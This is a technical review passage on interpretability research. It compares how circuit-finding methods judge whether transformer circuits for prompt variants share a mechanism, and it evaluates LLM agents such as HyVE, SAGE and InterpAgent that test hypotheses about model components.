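Before the softmax, a head's attention score from position $d$ to position $s$ depends on the residual streams at both positions and a matrix $\Omega$ that combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts, turns this score into a sum:

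$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Each pair of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ acts like a channel that raises the score when the residual stream at $d$ points along $u_k$ and the one at $s$ points along $v_k$. Because the residual stream is a running sum, each term splits again into one contribution per earlier component. For example, if an earlier head's output has a value of 2 along $u_k$, $\sigma_k$ is 3, and the other position has a value of 0.5 along $v_k$, that head adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score through this channel. Franco and colleagues use the term "signal" for the part of a component's output that lies along one channel.

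ACC++ then works as follows:

1. Start with the components that directly raise the score of the right answer.
2. For each head among them, estimate how much every signal contributes to its attention weight.
3. Remove the most important signals from the calculation, one at a time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.
4. Add the components that sent those signals to the circuit, and repeat the process for any attention heads among them.

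Step 2 uses the weight after the softmax because adding the same amount to every position's score would not change where the head attends. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits average 154 edges, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method.

The removal in step 3 shows what a head needs in order to attend to a word, but not what the model needs in order to answer. Franco and colleagues partly address this limitation by ablating some of the signals in the model, which often changed its performance on IOI. ACC++ also stops at MLP blocks, so it can't show what caused a block to send its signal.

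### Name order in GPT-2 and wording in Pythia

Franco and colleagues traced circuits on IOI prompts with 15 wordings, each with the two names in both orders, and clustered the circuits by the edges and channels they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of the names, with no clear divisions by wording within either cluster. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters that followed the wording instead. Two models of similar size can therefore both do IOI but be sensitive to different changes in the prompt, so prompt variants that reveal different circuits in one model may not reveal them in the other.

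To explain the split in GPT-2, the researchers compared a typical circuit from each cluster. Many heads received similar signals in both circuits, but the signals to name mover 9.9 had negative cosine similarity and may have pointed in nearly opposite directions. A language model then wrote a short description of each signal based on text that activated it. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attended to the name with that mark. When the correct name came first in the pair, it couldn't have this mark, and the signals had vaguer descriptions related to parallel or repeated structure.

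Franco and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms that use the same head. The descriptions are suggestive at best, since only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that fit their top examples significantly better than random text. A simpler interpretation is that there is one mechanism with two settings, at least from the S-inhibition heads to the answer. The S-inhibition heads' position signal should reverse when the names change places. The name movers evidently respond to both versions, since the reversed signal made the model prefer the wrong name in patching experiments by Wang and colleagues. The earlier steps, which mark the names, may still differ.

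In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. The distance between two languages' circuits correlated with how distantly the languages are related (0.88), but over only six pairs of languages. The circuits used largely the same heads, but the signals between those heads often depended on the language.

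### Circuits that differ but work alike

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. They kept the task and the prompt format fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten filler words, and then the first five words again. The model had to continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaced the repeated five words with random ones.

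They drew the words from four bands based on how often they occur in the Pythia models' training text. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same distribution of word lengths. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to the words' natural frequency. They used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used new prompts each time and extracted 75 circuits in total.

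The circuits seemed to specialise, judging by their edges. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index, which was too consistent to be chance. In the largest model, only 15% of the edges that appeared in any circuit were common to all five conditions. Circuits for rarer words were also bigger in the four larger models.

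But most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency. In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385 on average, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Even so, across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on prompts from another draw of the same band was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own draw.

To see whether each band needed its own edges, the researchers took the core common to all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. They compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the average gain on the others, and called the ratio transfer efficiency:

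$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the band the edges came from}}$$

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the other bands, a ratio of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point. The lowest ratio was 81%, in the smallest model, which is poor at the task.

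The label "specific" seems too narrow for these edges. Adding them closed the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in every model, yet the researchers also report that edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. The added set therefore probably included edges found in several conditions but not all. If so, the experiment is a good test of whether whole circuits transfer, but a weaker test of the edges unique to one condition. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of that gap, which supports the same conclusion.

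Transfer also differed by direction, which the average gain does not show. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands had an accuracy of 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare words. Under the rule that Rai, Geva and Yao used, this might have counted as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. When they repeated the core analyses on subject-verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, and the difference between directions was reversed in four of the five models.

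### Exchanging activations

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the models without using the circuits. They ran a model on a prompt from one band, replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model now gave the second prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and their success rates for exchanges between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

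This test is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. The exchanges took place at the layer where they worked best, usually near the end of the model (layer 23 of 24 in one model), where the residual stream may already contain the answer. Two completely different mechanisms would pass if they wrote their answers in the same format. To compare the mechanisms themselves, a researcher would have to exchange the outputs of earlier components, such as the heads that detect the repeated words.

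### A known difference and the smallest detectable one

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two mechanisms and ran their whole procedure on it. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After the first cue, the model has to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. After the second, it has to ignore the earlier tokens and answer from a table it memorised during training.

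In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers damaged recall but not copying. So before extracting any circuits, the researchers knew that these six models used different components for the two rules.

| Measure | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap (Jaccard index) | 0.79 | 0.21 |
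| Accuracy of a circuit on the other set of prompts, relative to its own | 99.9% | 58% |

Circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of 0.14 by chance. The transfer efficiency between rules was −6%, so the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The procedure can clearly detect a difference between attention heads and MLP blocks. But two mechanisms in a trained language model would probably have more in common, and the control doesn't show whether the procedure could separate them.

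In the main experiment, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage for a circuit's own band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The test detected advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute to resample ablation because they were no longer significant under zero or mean ablation. But zero ablation left the three larger models close to chance, where no advantage could appear. Under mean ablation, the measured advantages in those models were larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, but too variable to be significant. The circuits may therefore still be slightly specialised.

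Word frequency does affect how late the models' predictions settle. They settled 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. The same mechanism can evidently take more layers on some inputs than on others.

### Source-level and edge-level scoring

A transfer test can give a misleading result if the researcher scores whole components instead of edges. In edge-level scoring, only the edges in the circuit carry information from the clean prompt. In source-level scoring, every component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges. If a circuit contains one edge from a head to a later head, source-level scoring also preserves the earlier head's effect on everything else it feeds.

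When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the core common to all five conditions, edge-level scoring gave accuracies of 12% to 62%, while source-level scoring gave 51% to 99%. In the largest model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher with source-level scoring. Two incomplete circuits would both look nearly perfect under source-level scoring, and would appear to transfer to any variant, because the extra connections it includes account for much of the accuracy.

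Many circuit studies score whole components, as the original study of indirect object identification (IOI) did. This is reasonable if the claim is only about which heads matter, but testing a claim about how the heads communicate also requires ablating the connections between them that aren't part of the proposed circuit.

### How far the findings conflict

| Study | What changed between prompts | Edge overlap | Transfer |
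|---|---|---|---|
| Rai, Geva and Yao | Syntax, difficulty or subject matter | Medians of 0.45 to 0.55 | 43 of 136 pairs both ways |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order, wording or language | Clear clusters | No transfer test |
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence template | Almost none between two groups in one task | One intervention that had the opposite effect |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Averages of 0.37 to 0.76 | Mostly high, with some losses on rare words |

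The conflict is smaller than it appears. Copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one, so there was little reason to expect separate mechanisms. But a change in sentence structure can move the important information to another position or require an extra step. The finding that circuits for rare and common words are interchangeable is therefore poor evidence that circuits for different sentence structures would be.

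Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten filler words from the prompt in a test on Pythia-160M, which was the closest they came to changing the prompt's form. The new circuit's overlap with the original was only 0.54, but transfer efficiency was 97%. This extends their result to shorter prompts, although the model still had to copy in the same way.

The main disagreement is about what a difference in edges proves. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with an overlap of 0.37 that mostly worked on each other's prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao found pairs of circuits with a median overlap of 0.45 that failed on each other's prompts. The studies used different extraction methods and circuit sizes, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but no level of overlap seems to settle whether two circuits implement the same mechanism. The clusters that Franco and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found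 could therefore reflect one mechanism or several until someone tests whether their circuits work on each other's prompts.

The studies also define a circuit at different levels of detail. ACC++ distinguishes the position at which a head acts and the channel it uses, so a head that does the same thing at another position counts as a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues keep or remove each edge at all positions together, so their test would treat two variants that use the same edge at different positions as the same circuit. A study with the finer definition will tend to find more mechanisms, even in the same model.

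### Deciding whether two circuits are two mechanisms

Suppose a researcher has extracted one IOI circuit from active sentences and another from passive ones, and the two share few edges. The following procedure would test whether GPT-2 small uses a different mechanism for each.

1. Repeat each extraction on new prompts at least three times, keeping the size of the circuits the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five extractions for models with a billion or more parameters. If two active circuits overlap no more than an active and a passive one, the difference in edges is no evidence of a second mechanism. The edges that appear in most extractions give a better circuit than any single run.
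2. Score the circuits at edge level, and report the scores of the full model and of random circuits of the same size.
3. Test transfer in both directions, comparing each circuit with the other variant's own circuit. The noise floor should include variation between extractions as well as between test prompts. If only one direction works, check whether one circuit simply contains the other.
4. Exchange activations between active and passive prompts at the step where the mechanisms supposedly differ. If the S-inhibition heads' outputs from a passive sentence steer the name movers correctly in an active one, the two sentences use a common signal at that point, even if earlier heads produce it in different ways.
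5. Run the same procedure on two sets of prompts that are known to need different mechanisms, and report the smallest difference the test could have detected.

The control in the last step should resemble the suspected difference as closely as possible. Comparing IOI with addition would be too easy, because almost any test could separate them. A small model trained to find names by two different rules would be a better control for IOI, provided ablation first confirmed that the model used different components for each rule.

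When a circuit seems to transfer to a new wording, its score still needs to be compared with the full model's. The published IOI circuit did better than GPT-2 small on prompts that repeat both names. A test that checked only for a drop in the circuit's score would have counted this as successful transfer.

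## Using language model agents to design and run the tests

Language models already do parts of this testing, such as writing counterexamples for features that supposedly detect reasoning, or probe prompts for labelling attribution graphs. In the studies that did this, people decided the procedure in advance. An agent, meaning a language model that can run code and act on the results, also decides which test to run next.

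The researcher gives the agent a component, some prompts, and tools for recording and changing activations. The agent observes the component, states a falsifiable hypothesis, and writes prompts or designs an intervention to test it. It runs the test and revises the hypothesis if the result contradicts it.

### One hypothesis through the loop

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). It starts from a circuit that researchers have already found and tries to explain each component. One of their tests used a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, HyVE investigated head 16.1 as follows:

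1. It observed that, at the last token, the head attends mostly to the third number.
2. It hypothesized that the head is the main route by which the third number reaches the last token, so ablating it should greatly reduce accuracy.
3. It ablated the head and accuracy didn't fall, so it rejected the hypothesis.
4. It then hypothesized that the head is a backup, which matters only when heads 15.3 and 15.31 are out of action.
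5. It ablated all three heads, and accuracy fell significantly further than without those two alone.

The researchers' own measurements agree. Accuracy was 41% when they ablated heads 15.3 and 15.31, and 12% when they also ablated head 16.1. Removing only head 16.1's attention to the third number had the same effect as ablating the whole head.

The second ablation was essential because the first result is equally consistent with a backup head and a useless head. HyVE can try up to three hypotheses per component, and the researchers instruct it to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation.

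### How well HyVE explains circuits

To score explanations, Khan and colleagues needed circuits whose workings were already known. Their benchmark has 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. Each model was trained to follow a known program, such as one that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The agent gets the components and some examples of inputs and outputs. It has to assign each component one of five roles, describe what the component does, and work out what task the model performs.

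| Model running HyVE | Correct roles | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because guessing the most common role for each type of component would be right 64% of the time. In this benchmark, 32 of the 43 attention heads are "aggregators", which summarise several positions, and 72 of the 120 MLP blocks are "mappers", which transform each position separately.

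An agent can also guess the task from the examples without understanding the circuit. The researchers gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, which used the same Claude model as HyVE but not its fixed steps. It matched HyVE's task accuracy of 77%, although it intervened on the model in only 15 cases and never loaded the model in four. Testing does seem to help, though. Removing HyVE's testing stage lowered task accuracy from 83% to 69% with Gemini and from 75% to 65% with Claude. With the other two models, accuracy fell by 3 points or less.

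The three stronger models were better at forming hypotheses than at planning tests. On a sample of 17 components, their hypotheses almost always followed from their observations, with an average rating of 1.94 out of 2, but their test plans scored only 1.24 to 1.71. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half of its code failed, which left many hypotheses unresolved. Claude's code was much more reliable, but its plans were weaker. Human raters often disagreed about the plans, so small differences between those scores mean little.

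One weak plan came from the task about the fraction of "x". The agent hypothesized that a head reads a signal marking each "x" at earlier positions and calculates the fraction, and it planned to test this by ablating the head. Ablation could show that the model depends on the head, but not whether the head attends equally to all the letters so far or mostly to each "x". It attends equally, but in one description HyVE wrongly said that it favours "x". Comparing the head's attention to "x" with its attention to other letters would have shown which was true.

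On the Llama circuit, human raters judged eight of Claude's ten explanations correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini got one right and seven wrong, despite its high task score on the benchmark. The researchers had deliberately included four components whose outputs pointed towards the answer but whose removal made little or no difference. Gemini often wrongly described such components as causes of the answer. These results cover only one circuit, but they suggest that success on small synthetic models may not carry over to ordinary ones.

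OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since these tests. Code errors in particular are probably less common now, so the results are better evidence of where agents fail than of how often they fail.

### Agents that test single features

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 in *SAGE* to test explanations of sparse autoencoder and transcoder features. The system starts with ten passages that strongly activate a feature, proposes several explanations, and writes text to test each one. Depending on the activations, it accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or keeps it and tries another test.

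For example, an automatic label from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, described one feature as detecting negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", neither of which activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

The researchers compared SAGE's explanations of 120 features from three models with explanations that GPT-5 wrote in one pass. They first had a language model write sentences from each explanation and counted how many strongly activated the feature. Averaged over the 12 layers they tested, the success rate was 59% with SAGE and 30% with the one-pass explanations. They also measured how well each explanation predicted activations on new text. The average correlation was only slightly higher with SAGE, at 0.71 compared with 0.64.

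The first measure favours narrow explanations. If a feature responded to every "n't", sentences written from the explanation "can't" would still activate it. The second measure can penalise an explanation for what it omits, so the smaller gain probably better indicates how much SAGE helps.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which tests each hypothesis on 24 prompts, including positive and negative examples, edge cases and adversarial prompts. InterpAgent ranks hypotheses by seven measures, including F1 and Cohen's $d$, and revises them up to four times. In one case, it changed a label about understanding technology to one about informal French.

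A revised label ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. Each ranking included four revised labels and one original, so a revised label would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. The Claude and Gemini results are therefore close to chance, and the GPT-4o mini result is below it, although the paper presents the results as a consistent improvement. Comparing only the final revision with the original would be a fairer test.

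InterpAgent can also search for components. In one of the weight-sparse models from Gao and colleagues, it compared prompts with single quotation marks to prompts with double ones. It found two of four neurons that Gao and colleagues had identified by hand as helping to close quotation marks. One of the neurons it missed responds to both kinds, so this comparison could not have revealed it.

### Finding a feature for a given concept

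*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can find the feature that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text, among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own texts and measured which features activated on them. The researchers tested ten agents three times on each of 20 concepts.

The researchers scored each feature in three ways. Rank compares the feature's prominence on relevant text with that of an expert-chosen feature, which scores 100. Selectivity measures how well the feature distinguishes relevant text from similar and unrelated text. Steering measures how much more the concept appears in the model's output when the researchers amplify the feature.

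| Source of the feature | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest average) | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents could only measure activations during the search, so they couldn't try steering with a feature before submitting it. Tan and colleagues interpret the large gap in steering as a weakness in causal validation, but the gap shows only that selective features often steer poorly. It doesn't show that the agents would have misjudged a steering experiment.

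Some agents wrote very good counterexamples. When looking for a "cat" feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate feature with an activation of 33 on a sentence about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which activated it at 44, and "Catalytic converter", which activated it at 25. The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it.

Agents also misread clear results from contrast prompts. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 chose one that activated more on the English control (4.5) than on the Portuguese original (3.8). GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that had an activation of 70 on a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible in its report.

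### Reciting a published circuit

One natural way to evaluate an agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 this way on six published circuit analyses, including IOI in GPT-2 small. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but the same model did about as well when it was given a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one pass.

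Claude also knew the IOI circuit before the experiments. When asked about it without running any experiments, it listed all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads, along with their roles. It made a few mistakes, such as adding two heads to the duplicate token class. During the experiments, it never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly used different terms from the original paper, so someone reading only its report could easily have missed that it already knew the answer.

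To see whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with shuffled ones:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{original} + \alpha\,\text{shuffled}$$

Performance fell substantially when $\alpha$ was above 0.7, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. Performance changed little at lower levels, but the agent didn't necessarily need memory to fill the gaps, because the real pattern would still be visible across several prompts. For example, if a head gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention, "Mary" still has at least 0.4 when $\alpha = 0.5$, while the shuffled part lands on different tokens in different prompts. Giving the agent another head's results under the name "9.9" would be a clearer test of how much it relies on memory rather than evidence.

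An agent can also guess how a circuit works. Claude didn't recognise a published circuit for tracking which object is in which box, but it could often describe a broadly similar algorithm from one example prompt.

Agreement with a published explanation is also weak evidence because the explanation may be wrong. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The general label is therefore misleading, although the head might still play that role in IOI prompts.

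The scoring can also hide disagreements, because GPT-5 matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published ones for that circuit, and an explanation could count as correct despite serious errors. In one run, the agent tested head 9.9 with sentences about companies and other verbs, and concluded that the head finds the recipient of an action. This resembles the published account of a name mover, but the agent also concluded that the head carries position instead of the name, because patching it did not transfer specific names. The other name movers could explain that result, since they would still be copying the original name.

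### Swapping weights between heads

Haklay and colleagues propose an evaluation that doesn't need a published explanation. If two heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should hardly change the model's output. For each pair, they swap the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, and separately the value and output weights, which determine what it writes. The distance between the heads is

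$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{QK}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after a swap. They then use these distances to judge how well the agent has grouped the heads. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

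$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$, the score is 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages over the heads in each circuit. The last column gives the correlation between a grouping's score and its agreement with the published groups.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (mean) | Rank correlation with agreement |
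|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The published groups beat random ones in every circuit, so the measure detects some real structure. But its correlation with the published groups can't fully validate it, because the paper itself argues that published explanations are unreliable. The published groups score only 0.02 for colours of objects, and either the groups or the measure could be wrong. Heads in different layers might do the same job but fail when swapped, because they read different information from the residual stream. Backup heads could also hide the effect of a swap.

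The score also doesn't depend on the explanations. An agent that grouped the name movers correctly but called them duplicate token heads would lose no points. Memorisation remains a problem too, since an agent that recited the published IOI groups would get those groups' score of 0.21, far above the tested agent's average. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't solve all the problems they identify and call it a proof of concept.

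Khan and colleagues left IOI out of their benchmark to avoid memorisation. Another option is to test agents on IOI in models trained from different random seeds, where different heads may do the same jobs. An agent that recited the head numbers from GPT-2 small would then give wrong answers.
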